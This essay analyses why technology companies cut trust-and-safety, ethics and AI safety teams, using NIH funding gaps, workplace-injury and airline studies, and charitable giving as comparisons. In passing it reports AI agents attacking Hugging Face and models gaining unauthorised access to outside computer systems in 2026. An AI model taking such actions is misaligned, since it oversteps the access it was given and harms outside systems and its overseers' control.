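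The team also had limited influence while it existed. In a 2022 memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, could closely imitate living artists' work. It suggested blocking the artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either, although Microsoft said it had changed the product in response to the memo. Closing the team removed people who could give such warnings, but managers had already been free to ignore much of their advice.

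### Meta

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, two months before its first mass layoff. The team's 20 to 24 engineers and ethicists assessed civil rights and other ethical concerns about Facebook and Instagram. Meta said most of them had stayed at the company and now worked directly with product teams. That year, Meta also spread its separate Responsible AI unit more widely across product groups. The unit's director said responsible AI remained a priority.

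Meta then laid off 11,000 people in November, about 13% of its staff. CNBC reported that Meta's filings with the US Department of Labor listed more than 100 job cuts in trust, integrity and responsibility, and at least 16 in Instagram's well-being group. These were about 1% of the 11,000, though the filings probably left out most employees outside the United States.

CNBC also reported that Meta had ended the contracts of about 200 moderators. Meta described the cuts as the decision of Sama, its main moderation contractor in Africa, which had announced that it was leaving content moderation and cutting 200 jobs. Meta said it was working with its partners to keep its capacity to review content, and that it still had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, including 15,000 content reviewers. Even if Meta replaced none of the 200, it would have lost just over 1% of its reviewers,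 but the loss could have been serious for the African languages they covered.

In March 2023 Mark Zuckerberg announced a second round of layoffs at Meta and said he wanted a higher ratio of engineers to other staff. *'It's an especially bad time'* (Duffy, 2023) reported that he said Meta would continue to meet its "critical and legal obligations". The two rounds cut 21,000 jobs and had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back*. The losses included a tool that let outside fact-checkers add comments to articles.

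### Google and Twitch

Google cut at least a third of Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools and studies threats such as the surveillance of civilians. Its parent company, Alphabet, declined to comment on Jigsaw. A source told the Financial Times that Google's 12,000 layoffs had also included responsible-AI staff. Google called the newspaper's claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in its responsible-AI teams, but it couldn't say what proportion of the layoffs had affected them, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. Google could have dismissed some of these staff while increasing its spending on responsible AI, so its denial does not rule out job losses.

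Twitch, a live-streaming platform owned by Amazon, set up a responsible-AI team after users complained of harassment and bias. The team was to examine the algorithms that recommend streamers to viewers (Nelson, 2023, *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*). Twitch closed it in March 2023 and made every team working on AI products responsible for bias in its own work. It also dismissed some trust-and-safety staff. A former employee thought managers had felt able to make those cuts because they had recently paid for more outside moderators. The employee doubted that this would be enough, because Twitch broadcasts live and moderators cannot check a video before viewers see it.

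Twitch declined to discuss the teams and referred reporters to a post in which its chief executive blamed the layoffs on the wider economy and said the company took users' safety very seriously.

### Did companies cut safety staff more than others?

How much the layoffs cut safety teams depends on which staff are counted. Only Twitter published layoff rates for both its safety staff and the whole company, and its trust-and-safety department as a whole lost a smaller share of its staff than the rest of the company.

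| Company | Safety group | Cut in that group | Cut across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | Trust and safety | 15% | About 50% |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Machine-learning ethics | All but one person | About 50% |
| Twitter, later figures | Trust and safety | A third | About two-thirds by January 2023 |
| Twitter, later figures | Safety engineers | 80% | About two-thirds by January 2023 |
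| Google, early 2023 | Jigsaw | At least a third | About 6% |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Ethics and Society | The last seven or so people | Almost 5% |
| Meta, September 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Whole team closed, most members moved | 13% two months later |

Jigsaw's rate was more than five times Google's overall rate of 6%, but that does not by itself show that Google singled out safety work. Companies tend to close a few projects and leave most others alone, so some units lose far more than the average even if executives have nothing against their work. Google also wound down most of Area 120, its incubator for new products, which had no safety role. Small units that brought in little revenue were vulnerable whatever they did, and safety teams were often among them.

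Reporters also had more reason to write about an ethics team that closed than about one that kept all its staff, so a list of closures exaggerates the risk to the average safety team. Correcting for this would require a list of every safety team at these companies in early 2022, with its size a year later. That list would include Microsoft's unnamed teams that "grew significantly" and teams that shrank without press coverage.

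Data on job advertisements avoid some of this bias because they cover employers that reporters never wrote about. On the job site Indeed, postings with "trust and safety" in the title fell by 70% between January 2022 and January 2023. ZipRecruiter, another job site, found that technology companies' postings for "people safety" jobs other than cybersecurity fell by about half from October to January.

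Both falls need to be compared with the change in other technology jobs over the same twelve months. Recruiting News Network gives no figure for that change, although it says technology companies were hiring less across the board. Suppose postings for all technology jobs fell by 40%. One would then expect 60 trust-and-safety postings in January 2023 for every 100 a year earlier, but the actual number was 30, half of what one would expect. If all technology postings had fallen by 70%, trust and safety would have done no worse than other work.

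The decline appears to have been broad. Indeed laid off 15% of its own staff as job postings dropped (Wayt, *Indeed Lays Off 2,200 People, or 15% of Staff*), and its technology postings in July 2025 were still 36% below their early 2020 level (O'Brien, 2025, *Is AI causing tech worker layoffs?*). Trust and safety probably did worse than technology jobs in general, since it fell 70% in one year, but the two figures have different starting dates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

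Some observers thought Musk had made it easier for other companies to cut these teams. Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that monitors platforms, said Twitter had "provided cover" by going first. The dates only partly support this, since Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation in September 2022 and Microsoft shrank Ethics and Society in October, both before Twitter's mass layoffs on 4 November. The argument is more plausible for the cuts at Jigsaw and Twitch in 2023. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggested that chief executives may also have wondered whether the investment was worthwhile, because their companies had spent years building up these teams and still received constant criticism.

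### What happened on Twitter after the cuts

After the takeover, Roth said that Twitter was safer by some measures. Within weeks, by the end of November, he had resigned and told an interviewer that the company no longer had enough people for safety work, according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022). An employee who stayed said that Twitter had always had too few safety staff outside the United States and that abuse had increased in places such as India. NBC News found that accounts offering to trade child abuse material stayed up for months after Musk promised in November to act against them. Twitter replied that it had more to do but was improving rapidly.

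These reports don't include a measurement from before the takeover, but *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covers English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The researchers searched for posts containing hateful terms and filtered out harmless uses with software that scores how toxic a text is. Hate speech was about 50% more common in the months after the purchase than in the months before, and it was still high in May 2023. The keyword search misses hateful posts that use ordinary words.

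The study can't show how much of the increase was due to layoffs, and it does not attribute the increase to any particular policy. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts a week and moderators remove 40% of them, leaving 600. If layoffs reduce the share removed to 10%, 900 remain, an increase of 50%. But 900 would also remain if moderators still removed 40% and users wrote 1,500. A count of visible posts would be the same in both cases.

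Before he bought Twitter, Musk promised looser rules, which may have encouraged some users to post more abuse, and soon after the purchase he restored many suspended accounts. Hate speech started to rise shortly before the purchase was complete, so the increase began before the layoffs. In December 2022 Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers. The Shorenstein Center counted 17 policies against hate, harassment and misinformation that Meta, X and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023, so comparing Twitter with the other platforms would not isolate the effect of its layoffs either.

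Twitter cut some offices and specialities more than others, which allows a better test. The January layoffs hit Dublin and Singapore, while the new owner and most of the new rules affected the whole platform at once. If abuse then rose more in the languages those offices covered, the loss of staff would be a likely cause. Researchers would need Twitter's records of who had moderated which languages, and would have to allow for local events such as elections. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to think the layoffs made moderation worse, but not to blame them for the whole 50%.

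### What the layoffs can tell us about alignment teams

None of the teams above did alignment research. Google came closest, with some researchers working on related problems. Recruiting News Network reported that Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research divisions, was "relatively unaffected" by the January 2023 layoffs. But Google Brain mostly worked on making AI more capable, and Google was already using its research in products and planned to use it in a chatbot version of its search engine. The division's survival shows that Google protected AI research with commercial value, but it is little evidence of what Google would have done with an alignment group that had none.

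At Microsoft, the same commercial interest worked against the Ethics and Society team. Executives wanted to release OpenAI's models quickly, and the team's job included pointing out reasons to wait. Commercial interest could help or hurt alignment researchers, depending on their work. Managers are likely to keep those who make a model follow instructions more reliably, since customers want this too. Researchers who test whether the next model might deceive its developers are in a position more like the Ethics and Society team's, because a worrying result could delay a release. This conflict doesn't depend on a shortage of money, since OpenAI later closed safety teams while it was growing quickly.

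Reassignment could also do more damage to alignment research than to work on bias. A bias specialist who moves to a product team can still check that product for bias, if managers allow enough time. A researcher who studies problems expected in future models may have nothing comparable to do on a team that maintains a current product. The company could end the research and still truthfully say that it had dismissed nobody, as Meta nearly could about its Responsible Innovation team.

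Moderation had some legal protection that alignment research lacked in early 2023. Platforms have to deal with certain illegal material, and Zuckerberg's promise to meet Meta's legal obligations limited how far he could cut the staff who did so. No comparable law required companies to employ alignment researchers. But other AI developers wanted their skills, so a dismissed alignment researcher could probably find another job in AI more easily than a moderator could find one in trust and safety, although the researcher's new job might not involve safety.

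## Are company safety teams cut because money is short?

Money is often not the main reason. OpenAI closed or reorganised several safety teams between 2024 and 2026 while its revenue grew quickly. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and cut risk reviewers in 2025, when it was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. Both companies moved many safety staff to other teams, though some of OpenAI's researchers soon resigned. Companies have also moved resources towards safety. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

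### Shortage or priorities

Executives might cut a safety team because it costs money and brings in little. If a shortage of money is the cause, closures should be most common when revenue or share prices fall, and should happen at the same time as other layoffs. The teams should also grow again once the company recovers.

Executives might instead cut a safety team because it slows a product or because the team's leaders have lost an internal argument. If priorities are the cause, closures could come in any year and would tend to follow a dispute, a change of leadership or a decision to release something sooner.

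Some of the cuts of 2022–23 fit the shortage explanation fairly well. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team during the 2022 slump, only a year after a vice president had praised it (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). But companies were also hurrying to release AI products at the time, so we can't tell from these cuts whether the hurry or the shortage of money was the cause. Closures in good years are a better test, because money wasn't short then.

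### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It had a much smaller share of a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

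Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the shortage dated from the team's first months, which would mean the team had never been a high priority.

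Specialised chips were scarce at the time, even for companies with plenty of money, so OpenAI could not have met every team's requests. Executives had to choose which teams would get less than they asked for, and they chose one to which the company had made a public promise.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was closing the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) reported that they would join its broader research efforts. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and argued for rigorous testing and close links between safety and capabilities work. Kahn took this to mean more testing of current models and less theoretical work on future ones. So the two sides also disagreed about which safety research was useful, and someone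 who shared Altman's view could see the reassignments as an improvement.

OpenAI announced a new board safety committee less than ten days after closing the team and gave it 90 days to make recommendations, Fortune (2024) reported. A committee can review the company's precautions, but it doesn't replace 25 researchers. By late August eight more people had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman, according to a later Fortune (2024) article. Not all of them had belonged to Superalignment, so the number doesn't show what share of the team stayed. Still, a company that avoids layoffs can lose many of the same people within months.

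OpenAI next closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in 2024 and then Mission Alignment. Calcalist lists both among the teams the company had disbanded. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that Mission Alignment's seven employees all moved to other teams. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

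Mission Alignment may have done little alignment research. Platformer describes its job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Ropek, however, quotes a company description about keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values. If Platformer's description is more accurate, the field lost less from the closure than the team's name suggests.

In the most recent case, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro,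 moved after about five months to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

A shortage of money is a weak explanation for OpenAI's reported disbanding of its preparedness team. The company's annual revenue had risen from $24 billion to about $40 billion since the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026), and the reorganisation can't have saved much if everyone kept their jobs. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) links the change to a wider restructuring. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests", and the company had also closed Sora, its video app, so safety was not the only target. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company may want to look lean before a listing even when sales are good.

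There is a reasonable case for spreading safety specialists across engineering teams, because they may hear about problems earlier there and managers can ignore a central team's reports. But there may then be no single team that sees all of a model's risks, and outsiders have no obvious group to hold responsible. OpenAI did slow its next model, Astra, in August, so the reorganisation had not removed its ability to delay a model. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, only weeks before, which made the delay easier to justify.

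### Meta's cuts after 2022

In November 2023 Meta broke up what remained of its Responsible AI team. Most members went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said they would keep working on preventing harm and would now be closer to the products. By then its share price had more than tripled from its low a year earlier, so financial pressure is an unlikely reason. Meta was hurrying to add generative AI to its products and had started offering such tools to all its advertisers in October. Its statement doesn't show whether the former members made these products safer or became ordinary product staff.

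In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division, leaving about 3,000. The cuts spared a new group with many expensive recruits, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The division's head, Alexandr Wang, said a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Meta was planning $72 billion of AI investment that year, and Fortune (2025) rejected the idea that disappointing returns explained the cuts. It is unclear how many of the 600 worked on safety, so this case mainly shows that a company can cut AI staff while spending heavily on AI.

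The same week, Meta cut more than 100 people who checked products for privacy and other risks. Its chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, gave staff a different reason, which was that software could now make many routine decisions, so the company needed fewer people in some areas (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025). According to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), AI would review low-risk changes, and people would audit the results and still review anything new or high-risk.

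The savings were small for a company of Meta's size. Even if each of 100 reviewers cost $500,000 a year, cutting their jobs would save $50 million, less than 0.1% of the planned AI investment. Automation may be the real reason for the cuts, but outsiders can't judge whether it has replaced the reviewers' work until Meta publishes how often the software classes a risky change as routine.

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* suggests that the affected teams were the ones that helped Meta comply with a 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The settlement requires regular independent audits until 2039. If the article is right, Meta's legal duty to do this work did not protect the jobs of the people doing it.

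A growing company can also leave itself short of money for staff by spending heavily elsewhere. In April 2026 Meta told staff it would cut about 8,000 jobs, partly to "offset the other investments we're making" (NPR, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). Yet it reported record revenue that month and planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion, more than double the 2025 figure (Tan, Huang and Isaac, *Meta lays off 8,000 employees as AI casualties mount across tech universe*, 2026). In 2022, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg apologised for hiring too many people (PYMNTS, *Meta Workers Fear Further Job Cuts as Layoffs Begin*, 2026). An executive who says "we can't afford this team" may therefore be telling the truth about the team's budget, even though the company has chosen to spend the money on something else.

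### Moving people towards safety

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to expand its security work rather than cut it. The company had concluded that its new Mythos model was a likely target for skilled attackers and that its own use of AI agents was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

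Anthropic moved product engineers to this work before it discovered in July that its models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission, so those incidents can't have caused the move. The move was also temporary, and much of the work was not alignment research. Customers want reliable products and private data whether or not they worry about AI risk. But Anthropic gave up product development to do this work while its annual revenue was rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. A company that merely had money to spare could have hired more security staff and left its product engineers where they were.

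The incidents also led Anthropic to pause some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Neither company was short of money, so these pauses suggest that fear of another incident can quickly make safety a higher priority. It is too early to know whether the change will last.

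New jobs are weaker evidence. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a public list of AI incidents, reported that Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists. Under either explanation, we would expect some hiring at a company growing this fast. Safety staff as a share of all employees would be a more useful figure.

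### Computing power, access and authority

Even that share would leave out spending on computing power, which is much of what a safety team needs. An alignment researcher who can't run experiments on a large model may have to settle for small models, which may not behave the same way.

OpenAI's promise to Superalignment shows how hard such a budget is to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and then doubled its total every year.

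| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Team's share at 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Team's share at 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Team's share with most in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. On the most generous reading, the team would have had 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. On the least generous, OpenAI could have given the team one unit of compute in its first year, closed the team, and claimed that it had never fallen behind schedule.

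OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. Spending on monitoring therefore rises automatically when OpenAI runs its models more, whereas a research team has to argue for its share of the budget every quarter. However, monitoring looks for bad behaviour in existing models, so it can't replace research on how to prevent such behaviour in later ones.

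Safety researchers also need access to their company's models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused many uses of Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, prioritizing safety and alignment work in the move. If it had moved that work last, safety researchers would have kept their jobs and computing budgets but been unable to study the company's most advanced model while they waited.

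A team's authority can also change while its headcount stays the same. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to another research job in 2024, a year after he set up the Preparedness team. The team continued without him. His successors may have had as much influence over releases as he did, but a staff list could not show whether they did.

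### What this implies for a downturn

In a downturn, executives could be short of money and under pressure to release products sooner. A team that had already lost an internal argument would be easy to cut, and the company could truthfully blame the economy.

Safety researchers would also find it harder to move to other jobs in a slump. OpenAI could reassign 25 researchers in 2024 because the rest of the company was growing. If product teams were shrinking too, a company that closed a safety team would be more likely to lay off its members, and other AI developers would have fewer vacancies for them. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI, but a researcher who resigned in a slump might have to leave the field.

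A company might cut its safety team's computing power before it cuts jobs. Computing power is one of an AI company's largest costs, and with quarterly budgets executives could reduce the team's share within three months without announcing it. Slower competition could help in one way, since a company loses less by delaying when its rivals are also delaying. But a company that urgently needs revenue may be less willing to wait.

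Public goals, such as those in Anthropic's safety roadmap, help outsiders check whether a company has done what it planned. To show whether cuts to safety teams come from a shortage of money or from the company's priorities, companies would need to publish those teams' share of staff and computing power every quarter, along with the requests they refused. Shortage would be the better explanation if that share fell when revenue missed its forecast and later recovered, and priorities would be if it fell before major releases even in good years. Companies should also report where the members of a closed team were working a year later, and how much of their time still went to safety.

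Authority is harder to put in a table, but companies could say who can stop a release and how often others have overruled that person. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra in August. Outsiders would understand much better what the Preparedness reorganisation changed if OpenAI named who made that decision and explained whether the managers responsible for releasing the model could have refused.

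## What do other fields show about interrupted funding and safety spending?

In American medical research, a funding gap of little more than a month leaves some laboratory staff without a US job for years, and students and junior researchers are affected most. Companies with heavy debts or falling cash flow tend to have more workplace injuries, although in two studies injury records were worst at companies that only just met their profit goals. Charitable giving usually falls by less than share prices, but this pattern reflects the behavior of millions of donors, and AI safety relies on a handful of very rich ones.

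### Gaps between grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports many university laboratories through a renewable research grant, the R01. A late renewal can leave a laboratory without money from its main grant for weeks or months. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax, earnings and university payment records to follow people who worked in such laboratories. They compared how careers changed after a funding gap of more than 30 days with how careers changed in laboratories whose funding continued. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between the two groups, but it could mislead if the laboratories with gaps were already in decline.

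In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the share of people not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. The difference lasted for five years. About half of the additional people appear to have left the country permanently. People who still had US jobs after a gap earned about 20% less than people whose funding had continued.

Longer gaps did no more damage than shorter ones, perhaps because people respond to the uncertainty rather than the delay itself. A postdoc whose contract ends in June has to start applying for other jobs that spring, whether the renewal comes in August or December. If that is right, a funder helps more by deciding before the old grant ends than by shortening a delay from five months to three.

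In laboratories with several grants, a funding gap had no measurable effect. The heads of these laboratories could presumably move people onto another grant for a while. They may also have been better known and better able to find emergency money, so the extra grants may not be the only reason.

An AI safety group that relies on one funder is in much the same position as a laboratory with a single grant, and many individuals are in a worse position. The NIH laboratories' funding was delayed, but many FTX grantees never received the money they were waiting for.

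The jobs available outside the field are also different. An alignment researcher who loses a grant can often earn more at an AI company, so a funding gap is less likely to leave them unemployed but may be more likely to end their safety work, and going back would mean a pay cut. Tax records alone would miss this loss, because someone who went from studying deception in AI models to making the models faster would look like a success. But the company might employ the researcher to work on safety, and a few years' savings could pay for a return to independent research.

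Researchers could test whether funding gaps cause lasting departures using any funder's records of late and on-time renewals, much as they could with the Future Fund's payment records. But if grantmakers took longer over weaker proposals, more of the people with late renewals might have left even without a gap.

The NIH made 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year from 2015 to 2024, and 24% fewer R01s, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025). This is a harsher test than a delay in funding because many laboratories face a refusal. Economists who follow their staff over the next few years should learn more about what happens when a funder withdraws altogether.

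### Who loses a job, and who publishes less

Tham and colleagues found that students and postdoctoral researchers bore most of the job losses. A funding gap raised their chance of not having a US job by 6.1 percentage points, twice the average increase, but had no measurable effect on faculty, who often have permanent posts.

Young scientists also left after a much larger and more lasting cut. US military funding for university research had fallen nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Gross found in *Retreating from Science* that early-career scientists who had this funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. Universities produced fewer PhDs.

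*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, studied about 18,000 people at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared researchers whose narrow field, such as cardiovascular disease, temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal money with researchers who never experienced such a drop. The affected researchers published about 15% less, and the missing papers tended to be basic research of the kind that other scientists cite most. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% relative to the average.

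The fall in publications was entirely among faculty, although students had presumably worked on many of the papers that never appeared. The fall in new companies was greatest among graduate students and postdocs. Junior staff therefore appear to bear most of the loss in jobs but not in papers, so a test in AI safety would need to record both.

All these effects came from researchers who had not won a grant recently. Those with a new grant could presumably wait for their field's budget to recover, which is a reason to make grants long and avoid having them all expire in the same year.

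AI safety is a younger field with fewer permanent posts, so the harm from a funding gap may be less concentrated among junior people. The founder of a two-year-old research group can lose her salary in the same month as her assistants, though she will probably find new money sooner because funders know her. Losing junior people may also harm AI safety more than it harms medicine. If 300 early-career AI safety researchers had a funding gap and left at the same rate as the NIH trainees, the field would lose about 18 people. That loss would make little difference to American biology, but AI safety had only about 600 technical researchers in 2025 and is short of people to supervise newcomers.

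### When companies replace the money

The federal cuts reduced researchers' total funding by only 14%, because companies replaced part of the lost money. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any. The affected researchers became about twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but the additional patents received fewer citations. When a private company owned one of the researchers' patents, that company had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% that Babina and colleagues would expect by chance.

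Their explanation is that federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or sell their results, while company contracts give the sponsor broad rights. The source of funding also seems to affect careers. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the same research by Babina, He and colleagues, found that a larger federal share of funding made people more likely to stay at universities and less likely to join an established company.

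If philanthropic grants for AI safety fell and AI companies replaced part of the money, total funding could likewise look fairly steady while companies gained more control. Alignment research rarely depends on patents, so a company would more likely exert control through access to its models or approval of papers. The risk is greater for a researcher who tests whether the sponsor's own safeguards work than for one who works on methods every developer wants to use, since companies have some reason to share those methods.

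A government may also treat company money as a reason to spend less. In 2004 DARPA, one of the agencies now behind AI Forge, cut its budget for university computer science by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million. It cited the growth of corporate funding as one reason.

### Safety spending when a company is short of money

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines whether workers get hurt more often when their employer is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw thought safety would be especially vulnerable to cuts because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, which is also true of alignment research. They matched injury records from a US government survey for 2002 to 2009 with companies' accounts, and compared each workplace with itself in other years.

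Cohn and Wardlaw found that a rise in a company's debt equal to about 22% of its assets was associated with 5.6% more workplace injuries the next year. The average workplace had about 41 injuries a year per 1,000 employees, so this would be about two more. Injuries did not predict higher debt later, so they are unlikely to have caused the borrowing. But this part of the evidence is mixed, because a company's cash reserves and cash flow did not predict injuries when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

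The researchers therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons largely unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007–08 hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due. Changes in the oil price affected how much cash oil producers had, which could affect safety at their workplaces in other industries. In all three cases, companies with less cash had more injuries.

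Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that an increase in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Few companies see a change that large, and the effects Cohn and Wardlaw observed were smaller. The tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4% at the companies it helped, and the researchers scaled that figure up to 8.7%.

The credit crisis most resembles a market shock, but it provides the weakest test. The companies with debts falling due were in different industries from the comparison group, and their injury rates were already changing differently before the crisis. The tax holiday allows a much better comparison, but it shows what companies do with extra money, not what they cut when they lose it. The oil result is based on only 19 producers.

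*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also supports the general finding. It finds that injuries increase after a company breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its lenders more influence over its spending. An older study by Filer and Golbe reached the opposite result, finding that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

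In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared accidents at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating profit the year before. After allowing for differences such as flight length, foreign routes and the harsh conditions in Alaska, she found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

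The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines and was not clear at the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may constrain them more tightly. The leading AI companies are also large. If access to money protected the largest airlines, it may also protect AI companies' safety teams, at least until investors stop paying. If inspectors made the difference, size will help AI companies much less, because no regulator checks their alignment research as closely as the US aviation authority checks aircraft maintenance.

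Rose also looked at less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incident reports, but at the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. That last result is hard to interpret because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Anyone who used AI companies' own incident reports to measure safety would have the same difficulty.

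Later research disputes the idea that safety simply improves with profits. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied large US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 recorded accidents according to BYU. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports that accidents were most common at airlines close to their profit targets and less common at those well above or below them. Madsen thinks managers may unconsciously give safety less attention when profits are near the target.

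Caskey and Ozel found something similar in workplace injuries. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that clearly beat or missed them, according to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog. Deliberate cost-cutting seems a more likely explanation here than inattention. A manager 1% short of a forecast may be able to reach it by postponing some training, but one 30% short cannot, so they have less reason to try.

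This could be true even if heavy debt also makes companies less safe over several years. For an AI company, it would mean that safety budgets are at risk not only in a slump but also in ordinary quarters, particularly around a share listing. Twitter's cuts in 2022 fit the simpler view better, because the company was losing a lot of money at the time.

We can't use these estimates to predict how much alignment research a company would cut. A factory can trim its training budget by 5%, but a small safety team often closes altogether. Injuries also cost the employer money through lost working time and higher wages for dangerous jobs. An AI company would bear less of the harm from an unsafe system, so under the same financial pressure it probably has less reason to protect its alignment research.

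### Giving in downturns

Total giving by Americans has been fairly steady. List (2011), in *The Market for Charitable Giving*, found that it had mostly held up through good and bad times for half a century. List and Peysakhovich (2011), in *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts*, compared individuals' total giving from 1968 to 2007 with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Giving responded more to rises in the index than to falls.

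A student thesis, *The Impact of the Great Recession on...* (2015), cites an estimate by List that a 1% rise in the index predicts 0.19% more giving. At that rate, a 30% rise would predict about 6% more giving. A 30% fall would predict a smaller change in giving than a 30% rise. But forty years of national totals include only a few deep slumps, and List and Peysakhovich's data end just before the 2008–09 recession.

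Very large gifts have sometimes risen when share prices fell, and fallen when they rose. Mother Jones (2011) reported that rich Americans gave 66% more in big donations in 2001, during the technology crash, than in 2000. Big gifts also rose early in the recession that began in late 2007, then fell in 2010 as share prices recovered. So few people make gifts of this size that one or two decisions could explain this apparent pattern.

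A US private foundation must normally pay out about 5% of its average investment assets for each year, and it has until the end of the following year to do so. If a foundation's assets averaged $1 billion in 2008 and $700 million in 2009, it had to pay out $50 million by the end of 2009 but only $35 million by the end of 2010. A year after its assets fell, a foundation that paid only the minimum could therefore cut its grants by the same 30%. Over several years, giving can fall by as much as wealth, and a study with data only through 2009 would miss the cut.

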